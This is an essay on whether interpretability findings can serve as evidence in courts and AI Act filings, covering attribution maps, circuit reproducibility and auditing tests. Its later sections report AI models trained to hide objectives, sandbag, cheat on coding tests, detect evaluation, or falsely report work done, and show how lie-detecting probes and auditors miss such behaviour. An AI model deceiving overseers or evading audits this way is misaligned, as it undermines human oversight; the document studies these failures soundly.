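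The record also applies only to the conditions of the test. Jurs and DeVito describe an image classifier that recognised horses reliably but had learned to rely on a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. More tests on pictures from the same collection would still have produced good scores. Researchers found the problem with attribution maps and confirmed it by pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, which the classifier then labelled a horse. Suggesting experiments is probably the best use of such maps in litigation too, because the map does not have to be reliable if the experiment is.

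Alexander (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, asks what a court would be testing when it tests an AI, and expects courts to have to rule on each use separately. A language model that summarises contracts accurately may judge mortgage applications badly. Even a test of the right task can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

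Someone who loses because of a model's output may also want more than an accurate system. A retired judge writing for the Justice Speakers Institute argues that a criminal process is unfair if it denies the defendant a real chance to challenge machine evidence, even if the machine was right. Similarly, if the bank proves that its model is right about 99% of applicants, the mortgage applicant still doesn't know whether she is in the other 1%.

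### Models that people can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the usual debate starts too late, after someone has already chosen a model that nobody can read. She argues that if an after-the-fact explanation gives the same answer as a bank's lending model for every input, the bank can replace the model with the explanation, which people can understand. If the two sometimes differ, the explanation is wrong about the model in those cases. An explanation that matches 90% of the model's decisions misdescribes the other 10%, and a rejected applicant can't easily tell which group her refusal is in. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* makes the same argument about medical AI and cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found low fidelity in explanations of medical image models.

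The argument is sound for explanations that approximate the model, as LIME's do, but much weaker against experiments on the model itself. A finding such as "disabling this component turns the refusal into an approval" can be true even if nobody understands the rest of the model, because it isn't meant as a substitute for the model.

Rudin and Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, apply the argument to criminal justice, where police and courts use AI to match faces, interpret DNA mixtures and predict reoffending. In the *Cornell Law Review*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) call the commonly assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. They would make the government justify using a black box when someone's liberty is at stake.

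The best evidence for simpler models comes from tabular data, which is rows and columns of facts such as age, income or earlier convictions. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to assess defendants, can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues produced a short list of rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the rules are each right only about two-thirds of the time, so the result may show mainly that rearrests are hard to predict. Still, the rules are easier to challenge in court, because a defence lawyer can see at once that they treat young men differently from young women.

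A second example is closer to the bank's case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model predicting who would repay a home-equity loan, and then explain it. Rudin's team found that the best opaque and readable models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, and submitted a readable model instead. This is strong evidence that a lender can often do without an opaque model, though even a small difference can matter to a large lender, since one percentage point across 100,000 applications is 1,000 more mistakes.

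Rudin attributes such results to noise in tabular data about people, which lets many different models fit the data almost equally well. When many models are good, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to photographs or text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own and the model has to learn the useful features itself. Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, objects that machine learning cannot be made fully explainable without giving up the complexity that is supposed to be its advantage. Her objection is weak for credit scores but strong for language models. Garrett and Rudin's own examples include both kinds of data, since facial recognition works on photographs.

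### The bank and the chatbot

A readable mortgage model could be a table of points. In this made-up version, the bank refuses anyone who scores 4 or more.

| Question | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Do debt payments exceed 40% of income? | 2 |
| Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? | 3 |
| Is the deposit below 10% of the price? | 1 |

An applicant with high debts, a missed payment and a large deposit scores 5 on the bank's points table, and the bank refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 2 and got it. Anyone can work this out from the table without SHAP or a probe. The bank can also prove that its model does not use ZIP codes by showing the court the table. It could not do this with a complex model.

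The table does not show whether the model discriminates. Black applicants may have smaller deposits on average because their families have less wealth, so the point for a small deposit would count against them more often. But the two sides would already know that the model uses deposit size, so they could argue about whether it is a fair measure of risk. They could also count how many applicants of each race are denied a loan because of that point.

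If the bank has already used a complex model to refuse her, a simpler model cannot show why. Testing is more useful here because an expert can rerun her application with a different ZIP code and compare refusal rates for similar applicants of different races. Rudin's work could still help her lawyer. If an expert fits a points table to the bank's data and it predicts repayment just as well, the bank can no longer claim it needed an opaque model to be accurate. Supporters of simple models also want tests. *AI and Rule 702* (Garrett, 2024) calls for independent testing on realistic materials and a high burden on anyone who wants to use black-box forensics.

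No model that people can read and follow comes close to a large language model at conversation or programming. Garrett and Rudin's position, applied strictly, would keep chatbots out of high-stakes decisions unless someone justified an exception. The bank could still use a chatbot for a narrower job, such as reading payslips and filling in the answers to the three questions, and use the points table to make the decision. People could then check the chatbot's answers against the documents and measure its error rate.

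That arrangement doesn't work for a companion chatbot, because the conversation is the product. Its developer has to rely mostly on tests, which cover a tiny part of what users will say to it over weeks or months. A regulator who trusts only tests could still use some findings from inside the model. For example, a probe that detects users in distress can be tested on conversations where the right answer is known. The regulator would need to know how often the probe misses a user in distress and how often it raises a false alarm, but not what the probe's signal represents inside the model.

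## Would two analysts report the same finding?

The bank and the mortgage applicant would each hire an expert. If both experts ran the same software on the same model, and one traced the refusal to the model's early layers and the other to its late layers, a judge would have good reason to doubt both. The judge would want to know how much of each finding came from the model and how much from the expert's settings. Mahale's August 2026 study, which tested circuit findings for use in AI Act filings, measured this for one small model.

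### One model, 15,840 analyses

Mahale used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a task that interpretability researchers know well. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 156 components joined by 32,491 connections. An analyst looking for the task's circuit among them has to choose:

- the score that the software uses to rank connections;
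- what replaces a connection's signal when the analyst disables it, such as zeros or an average;
- the altered text that supplies the replacement signal, if the method needs one;
- the metric for judging how well a finished circuit reproduces the behaviour;
- how well a circuit must do on that metric to be acceptable;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts.

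Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but every run that used one of the seven ranking scores crashed, which left 15,840. Only 7,561 of those produced a circuit good enough to pass the analyst's own threshold.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act. The main version describes where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use language models for this step because their variability would have mixed with the circuits' variability.

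The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree:

$$F = 1-\sum_{s}\frac{k_s}{N}\times\frac{k_s-1}{N-1}$$

where *N* is the number of analyses and *k<sub>s</sub>* is how many of them lead to statement *s*. Each term in the sum is the chance that both picks make the same particular statement. Say ten analysts file reports, of which four make one statement, three make another, two make a third and one makes a fourth. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first and a second analyst. In 12 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 20 of them the statements match, so the flip rate is 1 − 20/90, or 0.78.

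The results for GPT-2 small were little better than in this example. The statements conflicted in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, that the behaviour was spread over many components in the early layers, accounted for only 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that it was in a few components in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%. Mahale also wrote a version for people affected by a decision, to tell them which part of the input mattered. Even in its simplest form, which allowed only two possible statements, the statements conflicted in 39.5% of pairs. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

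Mahale proposes a filing criterion based on these numbers. A finding is fit to file if the most common statement's share of the analyses is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance the regulator has chosen. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the share would have to reach 95%, 90% and 80%, so 41.1% is too low for all three. The 20% tolerance is arguably too generous, because if 80% of analyses gave one statement and 20% gave another, two analysts picked at random would still conflict about 32% of the time.

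An obvious response is to standardise the settings, but no single setting makes enough difference:

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs that still conflict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Ranking score | 70.2% |
| Replacement signal | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |

The last row is different because a circuit's size results from the analyst's other choices instead of being chosen directly. In this study, about a third of the accepted circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Much of the 73.2% therefore comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones, which are hardly competing answers to the same question.

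But the 27.5% average understates how often pairs conflicted, because circuits with 5,000 connections or more cover so much of the model that they all led to the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, between 34% and 58% of pairs conflicted. That range is probably the fairest summary of the study, and it is far too high for a filing.

Circuits of equal size gave more consistent statements than random selections of connections, which conflicted in 42.3% of pairs, so the method picks up something real about the model. However, the threshold rule discarded 52% of the analyses. One metric lost almost none and another lost 78%, so the results lean towards the first. Mahale also tested only one small model on one task, and says that nobody can infer from this what would happen at larger scale. A planned repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, had not started when the paper came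 out.

### Why several circuits can fit

Better software might reduce these conflicts, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt it would remove them. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's own criteria for a good explanation allow only one explanation.

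The study used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had learned XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and output 1 if either holds. A researcher who claims to have explained the network should be able to say which method it uses and where in the network the computation happens.

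The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where activity responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, with 159 different placements in total. Across many such networks, fewer than 2% had only one valid placement, and none had only one circuit with one interpretation.

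As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was idle. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks, are less ambiguous than small ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears at scale should show why.

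Some philosophers would question whether there has to be one right answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues would judge a breakdown of a network by how well it supports prediction and control. This is a sensible view of research, and it would allow two experts to describe a model at different levels without either being wrong. But it doesn't resolve the conflict over the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the level of description fixed and still found explanations that contradicted each other.

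An expert can avoid the problem by reporting only the effect of disabling a component, because that finding holds even if many other circuits would also explain the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that disabling a circuit demonstrates an effect but "not yet a unique localisation", and that researchers should say which other explanations their evidence cannot rule out.

### Different circuits, same computation?

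The best reply to Mahale is that two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They looked for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence of words, and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits across five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Circuits for rare words and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. A core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers also trained small networks that used separate parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. So the tests would probably have detected a real difference between rare and common words if it were large.

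Mahale checked whether the circuits in the study succeeded and failed on the same prompts, as they should have if they were interchangeable. On average, two circuits agreed about 60% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.015, which means the circuits agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

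This answer refutes the claim that all of Mahale's circuits were versions of one computation, but it does not show that good circuits conflict. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between two names, so they had no working computation to share. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. For those, a low kappa mostly means that their few mistakes were on different prompts.

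Mahale's software also relied on fast methods that estimate each connection's importance instead of testing it. When Makou and colleagues tried one such method on their larger models, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, the slower procedure that patches connections one at a time, recovered 79–99%. Some of the conflict in Mahale's study may therefore come from poor circuits. Regulators should still worry about that conflict, because the fast methods are published and popular, and a company could already file results from them.

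Even Makou and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a single circuit as the only mechanism behind a behaviour. If a late-layer circuit works just as well, a filing that attributes the behaviour to the early layers is misleading, even though no one disputes the computation.

### The dispute over permutations

Experts have already published conflicting findings about the same network, one far simpler than any that a court is likely to see. Given two shuffles of five objects, the network must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. It has only one hidden layer. There are 120 possible shuffles, or permutations, so a researcher can test all 14,400 possible pairs.

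*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and reads the answer off the product. The paper gave four kinds of evidence. The outputs followed the pattern expected from this method, the input and output weights looked like tables of matrix entries, the neurons appeared to contain the product, and removing the parts that should be essential under this theory ruined performance while removing the rest did not.

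Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network works by elimination. It sorts permutations into groups, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place, and each neuron helps to rule out one group. With 25 combinations of object and place, this is enough to identify the answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their theory equally well, and they could not find the matrix multiplication except in one trivial case. When they altered 128 networks so that each neuron's response ignored the sign of its input, the networks' error fell, which the matrix theory did not predict.

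Both papers passed peer review at the same leading conference, a year apart. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. In their account, the matrices only rearrange a small set of points, which explains why one team saw matrices and the other saw groups.

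Their test of the theories was unusually demanding because a theory had to let a computer program prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. Using the elimination theory, the program proved nothing useful for any of 100 networks. Using the new theory, it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, about three times faster than trying every input. The new theory also failed for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues say they do not fully understand those networks. Research on the task continues in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses these permutations as its main example.

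Wu and colleagues repeated the elimination paper's interventions on a network where they knew the elimination theory could not hold, and got results in the same direction. This is the most worrying detail for a court, because an experiment can match an expert's prediction without supporting the expert's explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same result. A cross-examiner should therefore ask what outcome would have counted against the expert's theory and in favour of another. The reconciliation came about 20 months after the first paper, and the parties to a lawsuit during that time might have had only the first paper.

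### Attribution maps disagree too

The bank and the applicant could still have this kind of argument if they used attribution maps. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such maps at work. Of these, 21 said different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

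The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on a set of German loan applications, which had 20 inputs compared with seven in the COMPAS data. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

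Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. An expert witness would struggle to defend either answer under cross-examination.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) partly defend the methods by arguing that they compute different quantities, because they differ in what they compare the applicant with and in what it means for an input to be absent. Asking which is correct therefore usually makes no sense. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions with every map. Their argument is mathematically right, but it leaves each side free to choose the quantity that suits it, so the court would have to decide which quantity matters in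 law.

Even if two maps agreed, that would not establish that either is faithful to the model, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes. Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows this by applying the same method to different models that make the same predictions. If the bank has replaced its model since the refusal, a SHAP chart of the new model may be wrong about the old one, even if both would have refused the applicant.

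### Ways to make findings repeatable

A regulator could prescribe every setting, so that two analysts who followed the same protocol on the same data would get nearly the same circuit. But any error caused by the protocol would then appear in both results, so their agreement would not show that the circuit was right. It is also unclear how a regulator would choose the settings. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, notes that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. A more modest rule would require analysts to repeat the search on fresh samples and report how much the result changes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers seldom do this. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

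Preregistration is meant to stop an expert from trying many settings and reporting the one that helps the client. Mahale published the plan and the pass marks before the main run, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. An expert witness could similarly file a plan with the court before examining the model, but two experts could still choose different plans.

Mahale's filing protocol is meant to address that gap. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, runs the combinations of settings, and reports what share of them support the statement it wants to file. The regulator never has to decide which setting is correct. The protocol's weak point is that a company could leave settings that produce inconvenient statements off the list, so the regulator, or the opposing side in a lawsuit, should have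 the right to add to it.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the permutation dispute as their main example and propose changing how the field reviews its work. Peer review happens once, before publication, while failed replications and small corrections are scattered across forums and chat servers. They want a shared platform where researchers can post such results at any time, debate draft guidelines, and gradually turn the best guidelines into standards for auditors. Software would track which assumptions each claim depends on and flag the claim if one of them failed.

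In response to the concern that standards could stifle a young field, Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise, and that nobody should treat them as a definitive checklist. A public record of known objections would help a cross-examiner, and might have shortened those 20 months. But the platform depends on volunteers it doesn't yet have, and its proposers say no one should trust such an audit system until people have tested it in practice.

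Forensic laboratories measure agreement more directly through proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their reports with the known answers. The FBI's quality standards require DNA analysts to take such tests twice a year. An interpretability version would send each model to several teams, ask them the same question, and forbid them to confer. Tests on models with planted behaviours could measure accuracy, and tests on ordinary models could measure agreement where nobody knows the answer. The tests would have to be hard enough to resemble real cases, and ideally the teams would not know which jobs were tests, because people take more care when they know someone is checking.

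A large trial of this kind could settle whether Mahale's result holds for the models that regulators care about most. Twenty independent teams would examine the same frontier model for the same few behaviours. Each would register its methods in advance and report in a fixed format, and only circuits that reproduced the behaviour on new inputs would count. If 19 of the 20 teams made the same statement about each behaviour, two teams picked at random would conflict one time in ten. If that statement also correctly predicted the results of interventions that no team had tried, a regulator could reasonably accept circuit findings in a filing. If a third or more of the pairs of teams conflicted, experts should testify only about the effects of the changes they made to the model, not about where or how it computes its answers.

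## How often are the findings wrong, and can they show that a model is safe?

Twenty teams could agree about a model and all be wrong, so to learn how often a method is wrong, researchers have to test it on cases where they already know the answer. The simplest case is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism the method finds in it is an error.

### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

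Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some kinds of map barely changed and still outlined the object in the photograph. Such maps mostly trace the edges in the picture, so they are not evidence of what the classifier learned. Plain gradient maps did change, so the result counts against only some methods.

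*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and co-authors, takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

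The paper collects similar false findings from AI. Sparse autoencoders have produced seemingly interpretable features from language models with random weights, and circuit searches have produced explanations of random networks. The paper also reports a new experiment with BERT, an early language model. Probes trained on BERT's activations told favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones far better than guessing at every layer. The same kind of probe was then trained on each of 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the paper's test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. The words of a review largely reveal whether it is favourable, and random layers probably scramble that information without destroying it.

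Comparing a model with its random copies can also support a finding. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies. Probes that predicted a place's location from its name did clearly better on the final layers of another small model than on its random copies. Training had therefore added something in those layers, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

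The statistics are easy to explain to a judge. If an expert makes *B* random copies, and *k* of them do at least as well as the trained model, then

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

estimates the chance of a result this good if training had made no difference. With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained model, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5%.

Suppose the mortgage applicant's expert testifies that a probe can read race from the bank's model with 80% accuracy. The bank's lawyer should ask how accurate the same probe is on randomised copies of the model. If the answer is 78%, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the ZIP code and other inputs, and the testimony is almost no evidence of what the bank's model learned. Lan and colleagues list skipping this check among the field's common pitfalls. Even if the probe passed the check, that would not show that the model uses race in its decisions.

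### What attribution scores cannot reveal

The software calculates SHAP scores from the model's outputs, so the scores do depend on the model, but they can still fail to answer the question a court would ask. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near one applicant, such as whether a higher income would have made a refusal more or less likely.

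Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for the reference applicants. It is linear if, whenever the model simply adds together a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the score it would have got alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. For any rule that turns such scores into an answer,

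$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity here is the guaranteed rate at which the rule outputs "more likely" when that is true, and specificity is the equivalent rate for "less likely". A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so nobody can guarantee that using the scores will do better than flipping a coin.

If a model's only input is income, completeness requires the SHAP score for income to equal the applicant's refusal score minus the average refusal score. If those are 0.6 and 0.4, the SHAP score is 0.2. It is the same whether the refusal score is rising or falling around this applicant's income, because the calculation doesn't use that slope.

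The theorem applies only if the input can vary around the applicant's value, the reference group includes people outside that range, and the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further away. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

A worst-case theorem may reveal little about real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict which way to move an input and whether small changes to it mattered much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input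 and rerunning the model, many times if necessary.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later paper, gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking puts every input above or below every other. The conflict arises because equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair. If income and deposit size rise together, one version of the bank's model may rely on income and the next on deposits. A complete ranking must then either change between versions or be wrong about at least one of them.

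Marques-Silva and colleagues think the Shapley rule should be kept. They attribute the misleading scores to the quantity that SHAP feeds into the rule, and propose another that avoids the flaws they found. Until lenders adopt something like it, the researchers advise against using the existing software where rigour is essential, which presumably includes court cases.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

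Researchers can use random networks to detect false findings, but to detect missed ones they need models that have something to find. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which one group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the automated scorer that rewards answers during training. The group also trained the model not to admit this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

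Three of the four teams found it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The losing team had neither the data nor the weights and could only query the model, so the game is weak evidence for interpretability. In Anthropic's later test of written explanations, an auditor without the training data usually failed, which suggests that the data mattered a great deal.

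In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor that could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one open model, and trained the models not to disclose them. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

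| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs in which the auditor found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. On the models easiest to audit, tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the auditor did slightly worse with the same tools.

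The individual cases explain some of this. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor noticed this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which displayed features about regulation and criticism of government, but in 15 with a helper model that wrote the opening words of replies. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder displayed a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor did not connect it to the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. A confession obtained this way may therefore be unreliable evidence in court.

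Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a better auditor might get more from the same tools. All 56 models in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false positive rate, which matters for courts. If an auditor makes ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour, all ten could be wrong.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In the main game, a red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones with odd habits. The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

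Most of the errors came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Probes for deception did better, and correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers across many tasks. But they also flagged harmless behavior, such as a habit of using double negatives, and the investigators could not tell which results to trust. In a second phase, the investigators trained each model briefly on correct answers. A single correct example was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full ability, but some harmless models improved too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to estimate an error rate.

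### Error rates for lie-detecting probes

Probes are easier to evaluate because researchers can run them on thousands of replies. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies in four open language models, using simple facts the models had been told to lie about. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On other kinds of lie, such as claiming not to know an answer when the user had announced a harmful purpose, the same probes averaged 0.67. On one kind, where the model picked a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes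 for two of the models did no better than guessing.

More training examples made the probes better at detecting familiar lies and usually worse at detecting new ones. A plausible explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that false positives could reach impractical levels when a detector's training data differed from the data it had to classify.

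With 3,000 examples, adding the activations of a single layer raised the average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. The advantage depended on the model, though, and on the hardest new kind of lie, a probe did best when given only the text and the probabilities of its words. For a different task, estimating the gap between two groups' average scores, Goyal and colleagues found that internal access barely helped, because the outputs already contained the answer. An applicant who wants to prove a racial gap in refusals would therefore do better to spend money on more test applications than on internal access.

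AUROC also conceals a choice. Anyone who uses a probe has to set a threshold for raising an alarm, and a good AUROC can go with poor results at the threshold a company can afford. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and checked what the agents reported against logs of what they had done. In one task an agent deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A probe for false claims of this kind achieved an AUROC of 0.979. Its results at three thresholds were less impressive:

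| False alarms per honest turn | False reports caught | Honest 16-turn tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

The figures in the last column are calculated rather than measured. They assume that false alarms are independent and that each task has 16 turns, the average, so the chance of at least one false alarm at the strictest setting is 1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup>. False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower these figures. Even so, a company that wanted to catch every false report might have to investigate a large share of its honest ones.

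Another limitation of this probe is that it examined a different model from the agent that had made the claims. Zhang and colleagues fed the agents' transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its activations. The score may be useful as a warning, but in court it would be evidence about how GLM-4.7-Flash processes the transcript, and an expert could not use it to testify about what happened inside the original agent.

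### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that 1 model in 100 has some dangerous property. Among 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the method flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless models, so only 95 of the 194 flagged models, or about 49%, are dangerous. The method clears the other 9,806 models, and 5 of those, or about 0.05%, are dangerous.

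A regulator might reasonably accept a risk of 0.05%. But the 95% would normally come from planted behaviours or instructed lies, and sensitivity may be much lower on real cases. With the false positive rate still at 1%, the figures change as follows:

| Sensitivity on real cases | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 0.05% |
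| 50% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 19% | 16% | 0.8% |

If the risk of deception is 1% before the test, a clean result from a test with 50% sensitivity only halves it. At 19% sensitivity, roughly what the false-claims probe achieved at its strictest setting, a clean result lowers the risk only to about 0.8%. The regulator would read "no deception detected" whatever the test's sensitivity, and could be wrong about the remaining risk by a factor of ten or more.

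A flag also becomes less informative, but more slowly. Even at the bottom of the table, where the probe misses four cases out of five, a flagged model is 16 times as likely to be dangerous as the average model.

Even a perfect record in trials leaves a method's miss rate uncertain. A method that misses one case in twenty would still have a chance of 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or nearly 5%, of finding the planted behaviour in 60 models out of 60. A perfect score in 60 trials therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 5%. Showing in the same way that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. The 100% in the table of false reports came from only 37 cases, so it is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 8%. All these limits assume that future cases resemble the trials.

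### Why safety is harder to show than danger

An auditor can follow up a positive finding by testing the model. In AuditBench, when the autoencoder displayed features about AI regulation, the auditor questioned the model about regulation until its answers showed the bias. If the features had been misleading, this questioning would probably have revealed that too. A false alarm therefore wastes time but need not lead to a false conclusion. A mistaken clean result is likely to go undetected because it gives the auditor nothing to follow up.

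Interpretability methods also cover only part of a model. A feature that seems to represent deception may fail to activate in some deceptive cases because a more specific feature activates instead, a fault called absorption. Lan and colleagues recommend checking how many of the relevant cases activate a feature, which requires a set of known cases.

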